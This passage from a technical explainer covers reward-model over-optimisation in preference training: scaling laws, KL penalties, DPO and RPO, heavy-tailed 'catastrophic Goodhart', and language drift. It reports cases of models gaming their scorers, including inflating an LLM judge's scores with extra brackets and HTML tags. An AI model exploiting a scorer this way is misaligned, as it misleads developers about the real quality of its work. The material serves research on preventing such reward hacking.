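Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the law still fit. The reinforcement learning law can't be right near the start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. The researchers tried formulas without this problem, but those formulas predicted the later part of the curve less well or needed an extra constant.

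With reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size of proxy scorer, while β fell smoothly as the scorer grew. A larger scorer therefore delayed the decline but didn't speed up early progress much. More comparisons also helped once there were more than about 2,000; with fewer, the proxy scorers were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times didn't.

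The language model's size mattered less than the researchers had expected. The 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both models.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to outputs unlike those in the scorer's training data. For instance, longer answers might be better within the range of lengths in that data, and the scorer might keep rewarding length far beyond that range. Random noise in the scorer doesn't easily explain the fall. The paper shows that if the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the expected gold score, though by less than the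 proxy score rises.

### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues then varied the KL coefficient, using a language model and a proxy scorer with 1.2 billion parameters each. Models at the same divergence had about the same gold score, whatever the coefficient. A larger coefficient made a run level off at a smaller divergence, and so at an earlier point on the same curve. They compared this to early stopping.

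The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence. This agrees with the theory, since the optimum of the combined loss has the highest average proxy score that any model can reach at the same divergence. In this experiment, however, the gold score did not measurably improve, so the gap between the two scores grew. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of all their other runs.

The penalty can be useful even if it only acts like early stopping. A run without a penalty keeps drifting, and a developer without a gold scorer can't tell when the gold score has peaked. A penalised run eventually settles, but the developer still has to choose the coefficient, and a bad choice makes the run settle before the peak or after it.

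Gao and colleagues warned that their finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training program. They had mostly used the default settings for PPO. PPO limits the size of each update, which also slows the drift from the original model, so even the runs with a KL coefficient of zero were still partly restrained. They didn't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

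### Why divergence is a poor yardstick

The two laws show that no single number of nats is safe for every method. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, and its score also began to decline at a much larger divergence. Best-of-n sampling only chooses among answers that the original model writes, and its divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model the previous one produced, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

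Divergence also includes changes unrelated to quality. A model that switched from American to British spelling would move away from the reference model without becoming better or worse. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

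Comparisons between closely related methods may be more reliable. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL coefficient for PPO and a second reinforcement learning algorithm, on Reddit summaries and chatbot conversations. At the same divergence, the reward model gave the two algorithms' outputs very similar scores. The comparison didn't include a gold scorer, so it doesn't show whether the outputs were equally good.

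### The amount of comparison data

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold score with standard deviation σ. If the scorer learns from M comparisons and the model may diverge by at most K nats, the average improvement Δ in gold score satisfies

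$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons provide information about at most 2M answers. The best a model can do with that information is to choose the best relevant answer among them, and the expected maximum of m normal draws grows only as $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$.

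When p is 1, the most favourable case, going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons increases the logarithm from 7.6 to 12.2 and raises the ceiling on the improvement by only 27%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the budget is smaller than this, the model misses improvements that the data could support, and if it is larger, the model risks over-optimisation.

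The experiment testing the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and proxy scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A fixed language model generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached grew very slowly with the amount of data, as the formula predicted. For the smallest proxy scorer, the square root of the logarithm of the amount of data explained 99.2% of the variation and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish the two fits. The test favoured the square root of the logarithm for the two larger scorers. The square root of the amount of data, without the logarithm, fit much worse in every case.

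The researchers also reweighted the 8,192 answers by $e^{\lambda r}$, which approximates the optimum of the combined loss without any training. The peak gold score followed the same pattern, so the scorer's data seems to limit the achievable quality even when the KL penalty is perfectly optimised. The researchers didn't train any language models against the scorers, so these results don't show where the gold score would peak in an actual training run.

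### Preference training without a separate scorer

Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on human comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the formula for the best possible model, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, and solves it for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

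Here β is again the KL coefficient. The last term is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the usual reward-model loss gives

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The language model now serves as its own scorer. Since there is no separate scorer to exploit, one might hope that over-optimisation would disappear.

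*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports over-optimisation in DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with other functions. The researchers used each method to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tried seven values of β for each method, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. With small values of β, which allow a large divergence, the models were often at their best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data.

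The reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues also fit these results, with the GPT-4 win rate in place of the gold score. The law's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fit about equally well. The results therefore support the claim that the win rate rises and then falls as d increases more strongly than they support the logarithm in the reinforcement learning law.

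The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest over-optimised less and showed little or no decline with IPO. This differs from what Gao and colleagues found about model size, probably because they kept the scorer the same when they enlarged the language model, whereas a larger model trained with DPO is also a larger scorer.

Preference training tends to make answers longer, so Rafailov and colleagues tested a length-corrected loss on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed how win rate varied with divergence but didn't prevent the decline in win rate, and may have made it worse. At small divergences, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one. The models evidently exploited other features besides length.

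Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how weakly the comparisons constrain the model. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. The DPO loss is then at its minimum both for a model that gives each of those two answers a probability of 50% and for a model that always gives the third answer, which nobody has rated. In a small simulation with short sequences, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data.

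This was hard to predict from the training statistics. For models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy at predicting preferences was clearly related to the win rate. A developer who wants to stop training early would therefore need a measure of quality from outside training.

### Results that contradict the early-stopping finding

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a KL penalty helped even though every run used early stopping. This suggests that the penalty does more than early stopping does. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models to follow instructions, using reward models trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the final answers against reference answers.

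| Model size | Before score training | Score only | Score and KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The penalised models had some advantage, since the researchers tried two to five KL coefficients for each size and chose the best. Still, the gains are several points at every size, which is hard to explain if the penalty only stops the run.

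PPO's built-in restraint may explain part of the disagreement with Gao and colleagues. Ackermann and colleagues used a plain policy gradient with one update per batch of samples, which has no such restraint, so an explicit penalty would have a larger effect. The two experiments also differed in their models, prompts and scorers, and no one has yet isolated the cause.

A second experiment by Ackermann and colleagues challenges the idea that divergence alone determines the gold score. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold scorer, and replaced the reference model with the current model every 200 steps or so. If each round reached its optimum, then after two rounds the model would be

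$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{2r/\beta}$$

Running i rounds with coefficient β has the same ideal endpoint as a single run with coefficient β/i. For example, five rounds at β = 0.3 should end at the same place as one run at β = 0.06.

For Pythia-1B, the model's summaries got a higher gold score than the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets, compared with 62.2% with the best fixed penalty. At a given divergence, resets also gave a higher gold score than any of the fixed coefficients. Resets helped two of the other three models by 8 to 16 points and made no real difference to the third. Lowering β gradually while keeping the original reference model gave only part of the gain.

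Two models can therefore be equally far from the reference model but differ in quality because training reached them by different routes. Ackermann and colleagues argue that long training within each round leads to regions where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the score, and where the reward model is more accurate. In their instruction-following experiments, a method that seeks out such regions directly did better than the KL penalty. Resets need many more training steps, so part of their advantage requires extra computation.

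*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) examines how reward model errors affect individual updates. When an error lifts a bad output above the average score for its prompt, policy gradient makes that output more likely instead of less. The paper's method gives less weight to outputs for which a small change in the reward model's final layer would reverse the direction of the update. It had the highest win rate according to the gold scorer in most of the settings tested.

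The effect of the penalty also depends on the source of the score. Ackermann and colleagues also trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. When fixed rules checked the answers and their format, a KL penalty lowered the final accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 52.1% to 44.2%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored almost the same with the penalty (72.4%) as without it (72.9%). When another language model judged the answers, the larger model's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.5% with the penalty and fell to 1.9% without it.

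Although the judge had access to the correct answer, models learned to inflate its scores with extra brackets and HTML tags. In the smaller model's unpenalised run, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the judge's score kept rising. Early stopping would therefore have prevented some of the accuracy loss that the penalty prevented. The comparison still helps explain why some developers drop the penalty for rule-based rewards, and why their success is a poor guide to training against a learned scorer.

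### Long runs on mathematics problems

Rule-based rewards don't entirely prevent over-optimisation. *ARMOR*, from July 2026, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, reached 37.1% after 140 steps and then fell, while the training reward kept rising. The researchers then resumed training from the best checkpoint, using it as the reference model, with different KL coefficients.

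With coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 (λ from 1,000 down to 10), the penalty delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. With a coefficient of 1, accuracy stayed stable but stopped improving. A second way of estimating the divergence gave the same results. Using the original base model as the reference made performance worsen quickly.

This failure differs from the one Gao and colleagues measured. The reward was correctness in both training and testing, so there was no flawed proxy score for the model to exploit. The model's reward rose on its training problems while its performance on new ones got worse, which is closer to overfitting than to over-optimisation in the sense used so far. The result shows that a KL penalty can fail in long runs even with an accurate reward, but it doesn't settle whether the penalty helps when the reward is inaccurate.

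The researchers also measured divergence in the other direction, averaging over the reference model's outputs instead of the trained model's. Larger coefficients sharply reduced the divergence used in the penalty but had much less effect on the reverse measure. The trained model was still losing solutions that the reference model would have found. As in the ten-styles example, the KL penalty increases only slightly when this happens.

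ARMOR adds one correct solution from the reference model to each group of 16 that the model trains on. This partly resembles training on the likelihood of reference text, because in both cases the model learns from solutions it didn't choose itself. The added solutions alone stopped the decline. Combining them with a training objective that allows larger updates on tokens to which the reference model gives high probability raised accuracy on AIME 2024 to 43.0% after another 200 steps. The researchers had used AIME 2024 to choose the checkpoints, so the results on other tests are better evidence. Accuracy rose from 15.2% to 18.1% on AIME 2025 and from 69.4% to 76.1% on the easier AMC problems.

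## What can be proved about the penalty

Experimental results differ on how much a likelihood term protects true quality, and each applies only to the models and scorers tested. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, so its usefulness depends on how realistic those assumptions are. Existing proofs show that adding the likelihood of preferred responses limits one kind of over-optimisation, that a KL penalty fails if the scorer makes extreme errors often enough, and that staying close to human language reduces reward, though the reduction can be small.

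### Training against the least favourable scorer

A reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons, and many different scorers fit that set about equally well. They agree about the kinds of response that people compared but can disagree about everything else. Standard training picks the scorer that fits best, freezes it and trusts it everywhere. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, instead look for the language model that does best against the least favourable plausible scorer:

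$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r}\;\Big\{\eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]+L_{\mathcal D}(r)\Big\}$$

The output $y$ comes from the model $\pi$, and $y_0$ comes from a baseline distribution $\pi_{\text{base}}$, such as the responses people preferred. $L_{\mathcal D}$ is the usual reward-model loss on the comparisons. The inner minimization selects the scorer that rates the model's outputs lowest relative to the baseline while still fitting the comparisons. A larger η allows a worse fit. The baseline is necessary because comparisons determine only differences between scores.

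Nobody could run this search directly for a large language model, but it reduces to a simple loss in four steps:

1. Swap the maximum and the minimum. This doesn't change the answer if the set of possible scorers is compact and close enough to convex.
2. For any fixed scorer, the best model is the usual optimum of the KL-penalised score, $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Its penalised score is $\beta \log Z_r(x)$.
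3. Only the search over scorers remains. It minimises $\eta\,\mathbb{E}[\beta \log Z_r(x) - r(x,y_0)] + L_{\mathcal D}(r)$.
4. Substitute $r(x,y_0) = \beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z_r(x)$. The two $\log Z_r$ parts cancel, which leaves $-\beta \log \pi_r(y_0 \mid x)$ and a constant.

Each scorer now corresponds to one language model, so training can adjust the language model directly:

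$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

The first part is the DPO loss. The second is the ordinary next-token loss on baseline responses, which developers call a supervised loss. Liu and colleagues call the combination regularized preference optimization (RPO). Other researchers had already added a supervised loss to preference training because it worked. This derivation gives a reason to add it, since the supervised loss has the same effect as being pessimistic about the scorer.

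DPO already contains a KL penalty, through β, but its effect differs from that of the supervised loss. For a single comparison, changing β changes the size of the update but not its direction, which always raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both probabilities can still fall, as long as the rejected response's falls proportionally more. The supervised loss adds a separate push toward the preferred response.

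### One comparison and three responses

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tiny example. There is no prompt, and the only possible responses are a, b and c, with true qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. The data consist of one comparison, in which a beat b.

Since the reference model gives a and b the same probability, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1 + (\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta\big)$. The loss is zero whenever $\pi(b) = 0$ and $\pi(a) > 0$, regardless of how the probability is split between a and c. The table compares four possible models.

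| Probabilities of a, b and c | DPO loss | Negative log-likelihood of a | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45%, 10% (reference model) | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.675 |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1%, 0%, 99% | 0 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The DPO loss doesn't distinguish between the last three models, although two of them are worse than the reference model. Adding the negative log-likelihood of a, with any positive weight, makes the last model the only optimum. The comparison contains no information about c, so in the original search the least favourable scorer can give c the lowest possible score without fitting the data any worse, and writing c then never helps.

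The example works out well partly because a won the comparison. Under the preference model that the theory assumes, a response with a lead of 0.5 in quality, as a has over b, wins only 62% of the time. When b wins instead, the same loss produces a model that always writes b, whose quality of 0.5 is again worse than the reference model's. Because the method is pessimistic about unfamiliar responses, a fourth response that was better than a but absent from the data would also get no probability.

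### The guarantee and what it needs

The guarantee compares the trained model with any other model $\pi$ that the comparisons cover well. Coverage is measured by the errors that candidate scorers make in estimating the difference in quality between two responses. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, over all candidate scorers, of a scorer's average error on pairs from $\pi$ and the baseline to its root-mean-square error on pairs in the data. In the example, $C$ is infinite for any model that writes c, because a scorer can be exactly right about a and b but wrong about c. It is finite for a model that always writes a.

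The theory also assumes that the true quality function is among the candidate scorers and that all scores lie between 0 and $R$. With $N$ comparisons and suitable settings for η and β, the shortfall in average true quality $J$ then satisfies, with high probability,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^{R})^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]}{4\sqrt{N}}$$

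where $\hat\pi$ is the trained model and ι grows with the number of substantially different scorers under consideration. Four times as many comparisons cut the bound in half. The responses that $\pi$ never writes don't matter, however badly the data cover them.

The main step of the proof compares the harm a scorer's errors can do with the loss of fit they cause. If the scorer's typical error on the data is $z$, the harm is at most proportional to $z$, while the loss of fit grows with $z^2$. The net harm is therefore at most $az - bz^2$, which never exceeds $a^2/(4b)$. Because the true quality function is among the candidates, the least favourable scorer also can't overrate the trained model by much.

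The bound is useful mainly for its form rather than its numerical value. Suppose $R$ is 5, $C$ is 1 and ι is 1, which is about its smallest possible value. With 60,000 comparisons, the first part of the bound is about 110, although two models can't differ by more than 5 points. Part of the excess comes from a loose estimate of the logistic function's slope in the proof, and a tighter one would replace $(1+e^R)^2$ with roughly $e^R$. But for a large neural network ι would be far above 1. Networks of a fixed size also don't generally form the kind of set for which the first step of the reduction is valid.

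Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, raise a different objection, which is that the guarantee needs a baseline distribution that the data cover well, and developers often can't obtain one. In UltraFeedback, a common set of comparisons, the responses came from a pool of models that included GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't see. The objection is weaker if the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses. When both responses in a pair come from the same source, a response appears among the preferred ones at most twice as often as it appears in the source's output, so the data necessarily cover the preferred responses. The objection is stronger if a developer uses the starting model's outputs as the baseline.

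Barla and colleagues use no baseline. They split the comparisons into separate subsets and train a DPO-style model on each. They then rescale each model's probabilities and rate every response by the lowest probability any model gives it, so a response that only one model favours rarely appears. Their guarantee also depends only on how well the data cover the competing model, but the proof treats every prompt and response as a separate entry in a table, with no generalisation between them.

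None of this guarantees protection when training against a frozen scorer. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that DPO-type methods never use a reward model to rate newly sampled responses, so their over-optimisation is a different problem. In the derivation by Liu and colleagues, the protection comes from lowering the scores of responses that the data don't support. A frozen scorer that overrates c keeps overrating it whatever supervised loss the developer adds, so the loss gives only the weak protection that the earlier calculation showed for reference-text likelihood.

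### Results with the supervised loss

Liu and colleagues tested RPO by repeating the training of two open Zephyr chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters. They trained the beta model on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts, and the gemma model on a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons. They used the preferred responses as the baseline and set η to 0.005. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to score answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 reports how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's own, and the rates here are corrected for length.

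| Model and test | Reference model | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, MT-Bench | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Gemma, MT-Bench | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Beta, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 7.2% | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemma, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 8.4% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO won 56% of comparisons against DPO for the beta model and 54% for the gemma model, on prompts from the same source as the training data. Each figure comes from 150 comparisons, so the standard error is about 4 points and neither result alone is clearly different from a tie. All the differences in the table favour RPO, but most are small compared with DPO's improvement. The exception is the gemma model on MT-Bench, where DPO gained 0.42 points and RPO added another 0.23.

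During training, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell steadily with DPO and stayed notably higher with RPO. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of less over-optimisation. The higher log-probability confirms that the supervised loss works as intended, but it isn't independent evidence of better answers, because the loss directly trains the model to raise it.

The best weight seems to be small. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) added the same supervised loss to DPO with weights from 0.01 to 0.5. At 0.5, the two parts of the loss were about equal at the start of training. The best AlpacaEval 2.0 result came at 0.03.

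### SLIME

A later method makes the likelihood of preferred responses central and drops the reference model. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine three losses:

- The anchor is the negative log-likelihood of the preferred response, with a weight of 0.1.
- The floor penalises the model for making tokens in the rejected response extremely unlikely. Rejected responses often contain correct grammar and partly valid reasoning, which the model shouldn't unlearn.
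- The margin loss pushes the preferred response above the rejected one in average log-probability per token, and stops once the lead reaches 1.5 nats.

The floor penalty for a token with probability $q$ is $\text{softplus}(-\log q - 1.25)^{2.5}$, where softplus is a smooth version of $\max(0, x)$. The penalty is about 0.14 for a token with a probability of 50% and about 21 for one at 1%, before it is multiplied by a weight of 0.1. The floor only discourages very low probabilities, whereas a KL penalty pulls the model toward the reference model's probabilities.

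Afanasyev and Iov trained three models on UltraFeedback, first by imitation and then with SLIME, DPO or SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses neither a reference model nor an anchor. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult prompts, and a judge compares each answer with one from a fixed competitor.

| Model | Test | Imitation only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
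| Llama3.2-3B | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma3-4B | Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SLIME did best in every case except Llama3.2-3B on Arena-Hard, where DPO did. SimPO fell to 0.7 for Gemma, which fits the concern about losses that reward only a gap between two responses. However, the experiment used one SimPO setting for all three models, and a different setting might have avoided the collapse.

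SLIME has no formal guarantee, and Afanasyev and Iov name this as future work. In their experiments, removing the anchor lowered Gemma's MT-Bench score the most, from 6.15 to 5.21, while removing any other part left it between 5.74 and 5.90. Changing the floor's exponent also moved the score between 5.66 and 6.15, with no clear pattern, so differences of a few tenths may be noise. The drop from removing the anchor is about twice that range.

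### When the KL penalty costs almost nothing

The KL penalty has a weakness that changing its coefficient cannot fix. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as true quality plus an error and examines how often the error is extremely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. The paper proves that if the reference model's outputs have heavy-tailed scores, a model can have an average score as high as you like while its KL divergence from the reference model is as close to zero as you like.

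To construct such a model, take every output that scores above some very high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of this group to $c/t$. Within the group, and among the other outputs, the relative probabilities stay the same. The average score rises by at least about $c$. The divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{p(t)}$$

where $p(t)$ is the reference model's probability of scoring above $t$. The share $c/t$ shrinks as the threshold rises. With a heavy tail, $\log(1/p(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the whole expression goes to zero.

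Suppose the reference model's scores exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-2}$. A score above one million then occurs once in a trillion outputs. Moving 0.1% of the outputs into that range raises the average score by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 points. These outputs become a billion times as likely as before, and the logarithm of a billion is 20.7. The cost is therefore 0.001 × 20.7 nats, less a small correction for the other outputs, or about 0.02 nats. A higher threshold makes the same gain even cheaper:

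| Threshold t | Share of outputs moved above it | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | at least 1,000 | 1.5 nats |
| 1 million | 0.1% | at least 1,000 | 0.02 nats |
| 1 billion | 0.0001% | at least 1,000 | 0.00003 nats |

Suppose scores have an exponential tail, so that the probability of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$. Moving 0.1% of outputs above a score of one million then raises the average score by about 1,000 points and incurs a penalty of about 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 nats. The smallest possible penalty for the same gain is about 993 nats, achieved by reweighting every output by an exponential of its score.

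Raising the KL coefficient doesn't help with a heavy tail. At β = 1,000, the move in the table's second row loses 20 points to the penalty and still gains at least 1,000. The formula for the optimal model also fails, because its normalising constant $Z$ is infinite at every positive λ.

The gain in true quality can be zero. In the example, 99.9% of outputs are just as likely relative to one another as before. If the remaining 0.1% are of ordinary quality and score highly because of the scorer's errors, average quality doesn't change. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Here "catastrophic" means that the model is no better than the reference model despite an enormous score, not that its text is ruined. The theorem proves only that such models exist. Kwa and colleagues think actual training would more likely increase the score and the divergence together, in which case true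 quality might rise as well.

Choosing outputs by their scores, with no KL penalty, has the same weakness. As the minimum score for keeping an output rises, the average quality of the kept outputs returns to its original level if the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail. For example, if quality follows a standard normal distribution and the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-2}$, an error above 10 has a probability of 1%, while a quality above 10 has a probability below $10^{-23}$. Almost every output that scores above 10 therefore does so because of a large error.

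### Light tails and independent errors

With light-tailed scores, a small divergence allows only a small gain in score. If the errors are also independent of quality, the factor $e^{\lambda r}$ in the optimal model splits into one factor for quality and another for error. As long as the tails are light enough for an optimum to exist, it then favours better outputs exactly as it would with a perfect scorer. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality can then rise without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper limit.

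The weakest assumption is that the scorer's errors are independent of the text's quality. Suppose a scorer is exactly right about very good and very bad text, but its errors on ordinary text are normally distributed with twice the spread of quality. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores go to ordinary text with large positive errors, so selecting for them brings no gain in quality in the limit. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation although reward models appear to have light tails.

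The evidence for light tails comes from two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference model. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

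Since random samples seldom reach the extreme tail, the researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed to attack language models. The best one scored only 2.24, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Writing it 1% of the time would raise the penalty by 13.35 nats and the average score by less than 0.03 points, which is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and both reward models are now old, so the result is limited evidence about current scorers.

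A scorer with a limited input length can produce only finitely many scores, so strictly its scores cannot be heavy-tailed. The theorem still matters in practice when the range of scores is huge. If scores span $B$ points, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average score to $B\sqrt{K/2}$ at a divergence of $K$ nats. With a range of 10 points, a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the average by at most 1 point. Clipping the score is a simple defence because it limits the range, but it can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward were capped.

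A different divergence also helps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study the Rényi divergence, which for α > 1 is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a ratio of a billion enters the average as only 20.7. The Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio and then takes the logarithm. At α = 2, the 0.1% of outputs that became a billion times as likely add 0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 to the average, so the divergence is about log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. It is the same in every row of the table, so raising the threshold no longer reduces the divergence needed to achieve the gain.

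Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the gain in score finite when the probability that the score exceeds $t$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$, for some constants $K$ and $\theta$. This condition allows tails heavier than an exponential but not power laws such as $t^{-2}$. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences chosen to attack the scorer, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy score closer to a gold scorer's score than the KL penalty did.

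### Drift from human language

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask how far training can move a model from human language if its reward depends only on the final answer. They consider models that write out their reasoning, $z$, before giving an answer, $y$. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This kind of training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it involves no learned scorer. They define language drift as

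$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $P_{\text{human}}$ is the distribution of what people would write. The average is over human text, whereas the usual KL penalty averages over the model's own outputs. Drift is therefore the model's expected negative log-likelihood on human text, minus a constant. The reference-text form of the likelihood term estimates the same quantity, as long as the reference texts are representative human writing.

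Their theorems assume that human language and every model in training give at least some probability to every string, and that strings have a maximum length. Under these assumptions:

- Supervised training has a finite limit on drift. Its loss on the training texts never rises above the starting value, which limits how improbable any human text can become.
- RLVR has no such limit. To prove this, Sullivan and Koller construct a model that shifts more and more probability to the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the correct answer. The reward never falls, because it doesn't depend on the reasoning, while drift grows without bound.
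- Any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. The perfect model never gives a wrong answer. People sometimes do, so the perfect model gives some human texts a probability of zero, and its drift is infinite. Mixing a little of the perfect model into the best model within the limit raises the reward, so the mixture must lie outside the limit.

The limit for supervised training can be very large. It includes the greatest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the training distribution. If the two probabilities differ by a factor of 2 at each token, this ratio is about $10^{30}$ for a text of 100 tokens. The theorem distinguishes finite from infinite drift, but it doesn't show that supervised training keeps text readable.

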